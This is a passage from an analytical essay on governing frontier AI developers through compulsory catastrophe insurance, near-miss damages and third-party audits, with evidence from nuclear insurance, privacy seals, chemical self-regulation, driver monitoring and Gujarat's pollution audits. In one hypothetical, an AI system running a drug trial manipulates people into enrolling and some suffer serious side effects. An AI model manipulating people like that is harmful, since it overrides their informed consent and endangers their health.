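Trout supports a mandate mainly for reasons such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, rather than developers' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause. The mandate's usefulness would depend on its design. If many companies had to carry about $100 million of coverage for all kinds of harm, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes, compete on price and wait to see what claims came in. Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy coverage, with at least $2 billion for named catastrophes. Policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological and nuclear weapons, and only insurers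 with strong credit ratings could sell them.

### Would anyone sell the insurance?

Weil argues, against sceptics, that insurers can price catastrophes that have never happened, because an insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability, only a price at which it is willing to risk its own money. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down.

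The record of nuclear insurance is fairly encouraging. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later experience showed that the insurers were closer. But their policies had limits, so they were pricing only the first part of the losses from a nuclear disaster. After inflation, the maximum coverage has barely grown since 1957.

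Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought about. Before September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers are reasonably good at pricing risks they know about, even very uncertain ones, and suggests requiring them to search for new threats.

Insurers can also get total premiums right while misjudging individual clients. Trout's evidence from cyber insurance shows that insurers have mostly collected enough in premiums to pay for large attacks, but it is weak evidence of whether they can tell a careful company from a careless one. In Shavell's terms, they may be unable to observe care. An insurer can still refuse to cover a developer that lacks particular safeguards, just as cyber insurers insist on multi-factor authentication. This works for safeguards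 that are easy to verify and known to be effective, but much of what a frontier developer might do to prevent a catastrophe doesn't meet both conditions.

Correlated losses are a harder problem, because a frontier insurer might have only five clients, all using similar methods. Weil's main answer is to limit the insurance requirement to losses that private capital can cover. Trout accepts that pooling works badly for such risks, but argues that this gives insurers a stronger reason to prevent losses, because they cannot count on other clients' premiums to cover claims.

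Many insurers may refuse to offer the required coverage. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, accept that the market cannot currently provide liability insurance for extreme AI catastrophes. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer several hundred million dollars of coverage, at an annual price of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million, but the better version of the mandate would require $2 billion.

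If the law requires coverage, a refusal to sell it amounts to a ban. Most large oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance, and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes how Iran's oil exports plummeted when its shippers could not get any. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford its premium, the system is working. That argument is good when an insurer has examined the developer and quoted a high price, but it is much weaker when insurers refuse coverage without examining the developer, because lawmakers can't learn from such a refusal whether the developer is dangerous.

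Trout's solution is for developers to insure one another through a mutual. If they can't agree on one, the government would force insurers to form a joint pool, much as US nuclear insurers share their risks. Either way, developers would have hardly any choice of verifier, because the mutual or pool would probably be the only seller. Trout sees this as an advantage, because a monopolist keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for. But having a single seller gives up much of the competition between private verifiers that Weil's proposal relies on.

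Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a fund and receive high yearly payments from a developer, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurred. Because the money would already be in the fund, victims wouldn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. Part of each developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety, which would give developers a reason to accept audits. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and could benefit from such a market.

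They estimate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of coverage at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within years. That would help fill the gap in the market, but it would cover only a tiny share of the losses from a trillion-dollar disaster. The bonds also need a definition of an AI catastrophe that courts or investors can apply, which could be difficult if, for example, a model only helped a human attacker.

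### Losses no insurer can pay

Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect losses beyond what an insurer can pay, but argues that many precautions, including security against model theft, containment during tests and close monitoring of agents, reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. Other precautions help mainly against extreme risks. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen may prevent almost no ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little reason to pay for improving it. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of these risks and require insurers to disclose their assessments, with liability for false ones.

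The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offers a way to make more money available to pay a judgment. Owners of US nuclear plants buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 covered reactors have to contribute. Each pays up to about $158 million per reactor, and the two layers together provide up to $15.5 billion, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can add a little more. If the money runs out, Congress has to decide whether to provide further relief, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

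Weil would make frontier developers share the cost of catastrophes in a similar way, which would give each of them a stake in its rivals' precautions. The contributions would add to what the responsible developer can pay, so they need not reduce its incentive to be careful. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to match the reactors' $15 billion. An AI disaster might also wipe out much of the developers' value just when they had to pay.

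The nuclear system has never faced that test. According to the Congressional Research Service, no US accident since the law passed, including the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, has cost the public more than the first layer of insurance could pay. The annual charge is also capped at $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. Price-Anderson also limits operators' total liability, which Weil would not copy. A cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but it removes the operator's financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

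The government could also share the largest losses with insurers. After September 11, many insurers stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices sharply. The price of each dollar of coverage for O'Hare airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout, and major building projects stalled because lenders required insurance. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage to businesses. For large attacks, the government pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible. If the deductible is $200 million and the losses are $1.2 billion, the government pays $800 million and the insurer $400 million. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year, though Weil points out that Congress could choose a different limit for AI.

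A similar backstop would probably persuade more insurers to cover AI, but they would have less reason to check developers carefully because taxpayers would bear most of the largest losses. The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, although the government can recover money later through surcharges on policyholders. Trout suggests charging for an AI backstop according to risk, so that dangerous developers would pay more. The government would then need to measure that risk, a job Weil hoped to give to insurers.

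Weil also proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe, when their systems cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might manipulate people into taking part, some of whom suffer serious side effects. A court would award the victims compensation, plus punitive damages for the larger risk that the accident revealed. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and courts see 100 such near misses for each catastrophe, they could charge $10 billion per near miss. The developer would then face the full expected cost without anyone having to collect $1 trillion at once.

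Punitive damages for near misses can cover the largest losses only if near misses are common. Suppose a court can collect at most $20 billion from a developer and its insurer for each near miss. Punitive damages could then cover a loss of $20 trillion if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $200 billion if there were ten. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models in advance.

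Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and proposes that courts impose the heaviest damages for accidents whose prevention would also prevent the larger disaster. Judges and juries would find it hard to tell which accidents those are. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that the US Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, so a near miss that injured a few people could not easily lead to a $10 billion award. Some states, including California and New York, generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages. Unless those states changed this, punitive damages there would give the developer, but not its insurer, a reason to avoid near misses.

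None of these payments could be made after human extinction, because no one would be left to sue or to compensate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could kill everyone, has proposed "apocalypse insurance" for this case. To be allowed to take the risk, a developer would first have to pay the people it endangers. If people wanted $10 each to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death, the developer of a project with that risk would owe 8 billion people $80 billion. At the same rate, a one-in-10,000 risk would require $8 trillion, which would stop almost any project.

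Paying in advance would deal with judgment-proofness even for extinction, since a developer that couldn't pay couldn't proceed. But this is closer to a tax than to insurance. No insurer would lose money by underestimating the danger, and the risk of that loss is what makes Weil's verifiers worth trusting. Soares suggests that prediction markets might estimate the risk, but people who bet on extinction couldn't collect their winnings. It is also unclear what to do about people who would refuse any price, or whether a developer could pay with a promised share of future profits, which would cost it nothing today. Soares presents the idea as a statement of principle, doubts that governments could run it, and advocates an internationally enforced halt to AI development instead.

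## Whether the riskiest developers take part by choice

Compulsory audits and insurance would be less necessary if dangerous developers would lose too much business by refusing a voluntary check. A well-known economic argument suggests that they often would. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. If checks are free and customers distrust any seller that avoids one, the best sellers volunteer first. The next best follow, because customers would otherwise confuse them with the worst, and eventually almost everyone takes part. Economists call this "unraveling".

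### How unraveling works and when it stops

Suppose a check can accurately measure how safe a developer is, and developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score but customers don't, so they pay $1 million for each point they expect the developer to have.

If nobody takes the check, customers assume the average score of 50 and pay every developer $50 million. A developer with a score of 80 could earn $80 million by taking a free check, so it volunteers, and so does everyone else above 50. The unchecked developers now have an average score of 25, so customers pay each of them only $25 million. Everyone above 25 then volunteers, which lowers the price for the rest to $12.5 million, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from the check, so customers learn as much as they would if the law required it.

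In 1982 Boyan Jovanovic analysed what happens when disclosure costs money. Suppose the check costs $10 million, and let t be the lowest score at which a developer volunteers. Silent developers have scores between 0 and t, so each earns t/2 (in millions of dollars). A developer exactly at the cut-off would earn t − 10 by volunteering, and the two amounts must be equal:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

A developer with a score of 30 volunteers for the check because it would earn $20 million after paying for it, compared with $10 million if it stayed silent. A developer with a score of 15 stays silent because it would earn only $5 million after paying for the check. The lowest-scoring fifth of developers, which are the most dangerous, avoid the check.

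This assumes that customers care about all the harm an unsafe model might do. If strangers bear most of the harm, customers will pay less for safety. Suppose they value only a fifth of it and pay $200,000 a point. A developer at the cut-off then earns t/5 − 10 by volunteering and t/10 by staying silent:

t/5 − 10 = t/10, so t = 100

Even a developer with a perfect score gains nothing by volunteering for the check. It would earn $20 million with a certificate and pay $10 million for the check, leaving the same $10 million that customers would pay it if no developer volunteered. Developers with lower scores would lose money by volunteering.

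Unraveling can also run in reverse. If every developer scoring above 60 began by getting checked, silent developers would have an average score of 30 and earn $6 million each. The developer at 60 would have only $2 million left after paying for its check, so it would stop getting checked. This would raise the silent group's average score and make silence look less suspicious, so the developers just above 60 would stop too.

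In general, the cut-off is 2c/v, where c is the cost of the check in millions of dollars and v is the share of safety that customers pay for.

| Share of safety that customers pay for | Cut-off if a check costs $5 million | Cut-off if it costs $10 million | Cut-off if it costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Half | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| A fifth | 50 | 100 (nobody volunteers) | Nobody volunteers |

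The cost here includes any delay to a release as well as the auditor's fee. The table suggests that voluntary checks work best for ordinary failures of AI agents, which mostly hurt the businesses that buy the agents, and worst for catastrophes that mostly hurt other people.

Making developers liable for harm to strangers would give them a reason to be safer, but not necessarily to volunteer for a check, because they would have to pay for the harm they caused whether or not anyone had checked them. An insurer that charges according to expected risk is more like a customer who cares about strangers' losses, so a safe developer can save money by proving that it is safe. If compulsory insurance raised the share of safety that developers are paid for from a fifth to a half, the cut-off for a $10 million check would fall from 100 to 40.

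Customers also have to notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information and another had to respond. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many responders were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Informed players mostly anticipated this, so withholding bad news was a sensible choice. According to the paper's 2015 version, they disclosed less often than the theory predicts.

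The effect on participation could be large. If half the customers in the example assumed that every silent developer was average, the bottom third would stay out even if the check were free, and nearly half would stay out if it cost $10 million. AI agents make frequent mistakes, which may give their buyers enough feedback to become more suspicious. But catastrophes are rare, so a customer could use an unchecked frontier model for years without learning anything about the risk of one.

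### Seals that attracted untrustworthy websites

Unraveling also depends on an accurate check. If bad sellers can pass, they may want a certificate more than good ones do. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found evidence of this among websites that displayed privacy seals.

Edelman measured trustworthiness independently of the seals, using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that arrived, and it installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and looked for spyware. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared about half a million of the most popular sites.

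Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for how popular the sites were and whether they were commercial. It also remained, though smaller, among sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses, which had more ways to fail the tests.

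A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, so the difference could be luck. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe tended to rely on their self-assessments. But BBBOnLine's stricter process was slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants. A strict voluntary check may therefore be accurate but reach very few of the companies that need it.

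TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both this and Edelman's findings could be true, because the seal did not limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer. One certified site promised free gifts, and a single registration led to 485 emails a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so this could happen without violating the policy. Still, users probably expected a "trust" seal to protect them from such email.

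Edelman's comparison is better evidence about who joined TRUSTe than about whether joining changed their behaviour. TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. In January 1998 it had 28 certified sites, and SiteAdvisor later found none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4 percent were untrustworthy. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which later attracted less reputable ones. The well-known companies now earning the first certificates for AI agents may therefore not be typical of the companies that will hold them in ten years.

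### Chemical companies that policed themselves

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, when the industry's reputation was suffering from accidents such as the one in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and reported its own progress. At first, the programme did not require outside verification of these reports, and the association expelled no members for failing to comply.

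In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The law required these facilities to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's total with what they would expect for its size and type of production, so that large companies would not count as dirty just because of their size.

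Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the association in 1990. This partly reflects who had already joined, since every member had to adopt the programme. But companies that joined over the next six years were also dirtier than those that stayed out. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to be members in 1990, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

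Membership did not appear to make companies cleaner. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study, but members improved more slowly than other companies. When King and Lenox looked at changes within each company, they found no significant effect. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier compared with other companies.

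Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining from the differences between companies that joined and those that did not. For example, a company under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey may find it cheaper to join, but that pressure should not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. They used such differences to estimate how membership affected pollution at 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. They found no overall reduction relative to plant size, and some estimates showed an increase.

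Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory for members from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the two results suggest that adding a certifier may not be enough to make a weak voluntary programme work. If a certifier mainly checks whether a company has the right procedures, the company can pass without polluting less. Illinois's AI audits could have a similar problem, since auditors judge developers against frameworks the developers wrote.

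### Drivers who agreed to be monitored

Voluntary checks have attracted safer drivers in car insurance. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large US insurer that offered new customers a discount for plugging a tracking device into their cars. The device recorded mileage, speed, night driving and harsh braking for up to six months. The initial discount averaged 4.6 percent, and drivers who completed the programme later got a discount or surcharge based on how they drove. The study covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

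Drivers who completed the programme had 22 percent fewer accidents that led to claims in the following six months than drivers without the device. Because the insurer had removed the device by then, the gap mostly reflects differences between the drivers. Monitoring also made people drive more safely. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the same drivers were about 30 percent safer during a fully monitored period than afterwards.

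However, only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the programme, so riskier drivers could easily go unnoticed among the large majority who did not. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid being tracked. The insurer also kept the base price the same for people who refused, because raising it could have lost customers to competitors. Unraveling requires people to lose a lot by not disclosing, and these drivers lost little more than a discount.

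A mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, as Trout proposes, might not have this problem. If it were the only seller of compulsory insurance, it could charge a developer heavily for refusing a check without losing that developer to a rival. Ordinary insurers of AI agents would find this harder, especially while companies can get accidental coverage from policies that don't mention AI.

The improvement in driving also largely disappeared when monitoring ended. If developers behave similarly, an audit of a few weeks each year would overstate how safely they operate in the other months. Jin and Vasserman add that people who refused monitoring may be less able to improve their driving, so compulsory monitoring might produce an improvement of less than 30 percent. Compulsory audits could likewise achieve less with AI developers that lack the staff and methods to fix what an auditor finds.

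### Which AI developers have signed up

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows which large developers accept voluntary commitments when the law gives them a reason to. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Kroet (2025), about 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. The European Commission's list in September 2026 included 21 companies that had signed the whole code, and xAI, which had signed only one chapter.

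The table compares this with an earlier set of voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House, beginning in 2023.

| Developer | White House commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Signed | Signed in full |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | Signed in full |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Signed | Refused |
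| Chinese developers | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Fewer companies have accepted outside checks than the number of signatures suggests. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and many signatories, such as the writing-software company Writer, are not known for building them, so they can sign without expecting the chapter to require much of them. The choices of the few companies that train frontier models are more informative, and most of the large Western ones signed.

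Developers that signed the EU's code of practice had legal reasons to do so. A company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. It also loses the legal certainty that signatories get, according to *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (Reuters, 2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could also expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. The high participation is therefore weak evidence of what developers would do without a law behind the code.

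A company's refusal to sign is also weak evidence of how dangerous it is. Meta objected to the code as a whole, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path, so its refusal may have had little to do with outside safety checks. It later signed the White House Accord, which promises external auditors. According to TechInformed, xAI called the parts it rejected "overreach", but it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks. The absence of Chinese companies may matter more for safety, since businesses worldwide can download their models, but these companies may have stayed out because they have less to gain from European regulators' goodwill.

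The White House commitments show that companies can sign a promise without giving outsiders much evidence that they have kept it. Seven companies signed in July 2023, and nine more signed later. Among other things, they promised to have their models tested by outsiders before release and to protect the models' weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies on public evidence of compliance. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

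A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. But it shows that unraveling had not happened. If customers and investors had treated silence about security as a bad sign, companies with good security would have had a strong reason to provide evidence of it, and they could have hired an auditor to confirm it without revealing secrets.

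OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published results from external testers in documents about new models. This is more informative than a signature, but the developer usually controls what gets published. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. Readers often cannot tell whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. A developer can therefore look open while withholding its worst results, which is much easier than refusing every check.

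### Finding out whether the holdouts are more dangerous

None of this shows whether the AI developers that avoid checks are riskier than those that accept them. To find out, researchers would need to measure the risk of both groups in the same way. Edelman could do this because SiteAdvisor tested websites whether or not they had a seal, and King and Lenox could because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Some compulsory reporting may therefore be needed even to learn whether voluntary checks work.

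For AI, a public body or a group of researchers could run the same safety tests on every publicly available model. They would not need the developer's consent, as long as its terms of service allowed testing. The tests would reveal little about a developer's internal security or the models it uses only internally. Compulsory incident reports could cover some of those risks, but researchers would have to account for the fact that careful developers might notice and report more incidents.

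Differences in risk are easier to measure among AI agents because there are many more of them. Suppose 1 percent of certified agents and 2 percent of uncertified ones cause a serious loss each year. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 of each for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, they would not know whether certification made agents safer or safer agents were more likely to get certified. They could separate these effects by comparing each agent's losses before and after certification with those of similar agents that never applied, much as Jin and Vasserman compared drivers. Insurers have some of the necessary data, but only for agents they cover.

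There are too few frontier developers for a study of this kind, but Illinois will make a useful comparison possible in 2028, when it starts requiring audits of developers that had refused them as well as those that had volunteered. If auditors gave both groups the same tests in the first year, the results would show whether the developers that had refused had more problems to hide. Illinois does not require common tests, so the auditors or the developers would have to agree on them.

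Knowing which audits developers start and then abandon would also help. In the car insurance programme, 27 percent of drivers who began monitoring did not finish. Almost all quit during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect and they could leave without a penalty. Their claims record was only 4 percent better than that of drivers who refused monitoring from the start. An AI developer that sees a critical draft report might likewise end the audit and never mention it. Auditors could prevent such concealment by publishing a notice whenever they begin an audit, much as medical researchers register trials before they know the results.

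## Whether verifiers report accurately, and who oversees them

Verifying every developer does little good if verifiers report what their clients want to hear. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to lose the next three years' business if it writes a critical report. Reporting problems honestly would then cost the auditor $6 million, while leniency would cost it nothing unless somebody found out. The auditor has the same financial incentive whether the developer hired it voluntarily or because Illinois law required it.

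Making verification compulsory may increase demand for lenient verifiers. A developer that expects to fail can skip a voluntary check, but when the law requires one, that developer has to find a verifier willing to pass it. Developers that volunteer for checks often want to impress customers, so some may prefer a verifier known for being strict.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court order has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000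 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

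1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

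The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers repeated some readings at these plants too. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of readings met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59 percent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

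Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came mostly from the incentives and not from more honest firms taking part. The improvement was incomplete, since particulate readings under the new system still clustered below the limit more than readings from the repeat checks did.

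Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 28 percent (0.21 standard deviations) about six months after the last audits, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network to which the economists belong. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

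The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency can still win an auditor business, even with some repeat checks. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee without doing any more work. And random assignment is not enough if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

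Gujarat adopted part of the system permanently. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed price, according to J-PAL. The experiment lasted only two years, however, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with auditors. Better incentives for auditors also did not increase participation. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, although the state could legally close them for it.

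AI audits would be harder to repeat, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, while two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. The Gujarat findings are therefore a better guide to the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised, than to judgments like these.

### Credit ratings before 2008

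Reputation may not be enough to keep a verifier honest, although some people expect it to be, especially if a few well-known firms dominate the market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main credit-rating agencies had good reputations, dominated their market and were officially recognized by US regulators. But the banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate those securities and could take their business elsewhere. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

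Wrong ratings do not by themselves prove bias, because many investors with their own money at stake also misjudged the housing market. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to proving it. In one, a rating agency's surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

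Weil expects the same pressure on verifiers of AI developers. Reputation may protect the public even less in their case. Borrowers who cannot pay usually default within a few years, but a dangerous model could go a long time without causing a catastrophe, and its verifier could look careful the whole time.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to be paid in advance, so that issuers could not withhold a fee because they disliked a rating. The Illinois and California bans on result-dependent fees similarly prevent a developer from paying more for a good report, but the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year.

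### Whether insurers do better

An insurer also wants to keep its clients, but it pays when it misjudges them. Weil thinks the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which supporters of private verifiers often cite, is a better argument for insurance. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which looks like the conflict of interest that the rating agencies had. Weil argues that the tests have stayed rigorous because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. That would be less true of a frontier model that could harm people who didn't buy it.

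Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and rates how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Carmakers cannot shop for a better rating, and the insurers do not lose business over a bad one, because their clients are drivers. In this respect the institute is more independent than the insurers in Weil's proposal would be, since each of them would have the developer as a client. Companies that insure thousands of businesses using AI could create a closer equivalent by jointly funding tests of frontier models. They would have good reason to do so only if their policies covered failures of the underlying model, which the 2026 plan for insuring agents advises them to exclude for now.

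Hartford Steam Boiler, which opened in 1866, sold boiler insurance together with regular inspections. Many US states now require boiler inspections and accept those done by insurers. When an insurer does the inspection, the inspector's employer pays if the boiler explodes. Boilers became much safer in the century after 1866, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurers, because better materials and engineering codes also contributed.

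A more recent example is American Nuclear Insurers, which, according to Trout, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. Studies also suggest that pollution insurance reduces rare disasters such as oil spills, though it sometimes makes companies more careless about small, frequent releases.

Cyber insurance has a weaker record, partly because lawyers kept investigators' findings from policyholders. Attackers also change their methods quickly, so insurers struggle to know which precautions will still be worth paying for next year. An insurer that helps a client improve its security may lose that client to a rival, which can charge less because the client is now safer. Coverage for ransom payments may make a company a more attractive target. One study that Trout cites found that insurers' growing use of data and technology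 had changed their behavior little.

Other kinds of insurance have had similar problems. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly taught them how to avoid lawsuits, and one study of car insurance found strong evidence that being insured made people drive less carefully. Insurers have a financial reason to reduce claims, but reducing claims does not always reduce harm.

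Trout argues that whether insurers succeed in an industry depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. The table applies these conditions to two parts of the AI industry.

| Condition that favours safety | Why it helps | Insurance for AI agents today | Compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large policyholders | Detailed inspections are worth their cost | Mostly missing, since many clients are small | Present |
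| Rare, very large losses to outsiders | The insurer cannot wait for claims to teach it about the risk | Mostly missing | Present |
| Clear and strict liability | Preventing harm works better than arguing in court | Uncertain | Uncertain unless lawmakers change it |
| A specialist insurer, ideally a mutual | It knows the industry, and a mutual's owners benefit from safety | Some specialists, but most coverage comes from general policies | Possible, but none exists yet |
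| Little competition between insurers | An insurer keeps the benefit of the safety research it funds | Missing | Likely, because there would probably be one seller |

Frontier developers fit these conditions better than most businesses that use AI agents. But if developers are liable only for falling below the industry's usual standard of care, an insurer that covers all of them has a reason to keep that standard low, because research that made everyone safer could raise what courts expect of its clients. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best with strict liability.

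Delay is another problem. People who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often fell ill decades later, when it was too late for an insurer to raise the responsible company's premium. Harm from AI could be similarly delayed. If thieves copied a model's weights this year and used them in an attack in 2031, the developer might have changed insurers several times in between.

An insurer that assesses its client accurately may still withhold the assessment, because a critical one could help injured people win in court. Weil's proposed disclosure duty would make such assessments harder to withhold.

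### How much an AI audit can establish

An honest verifier can still be wrong if the developer hides something from it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the developer.

- AAL-1 is the best that auditors currently do. They rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
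- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

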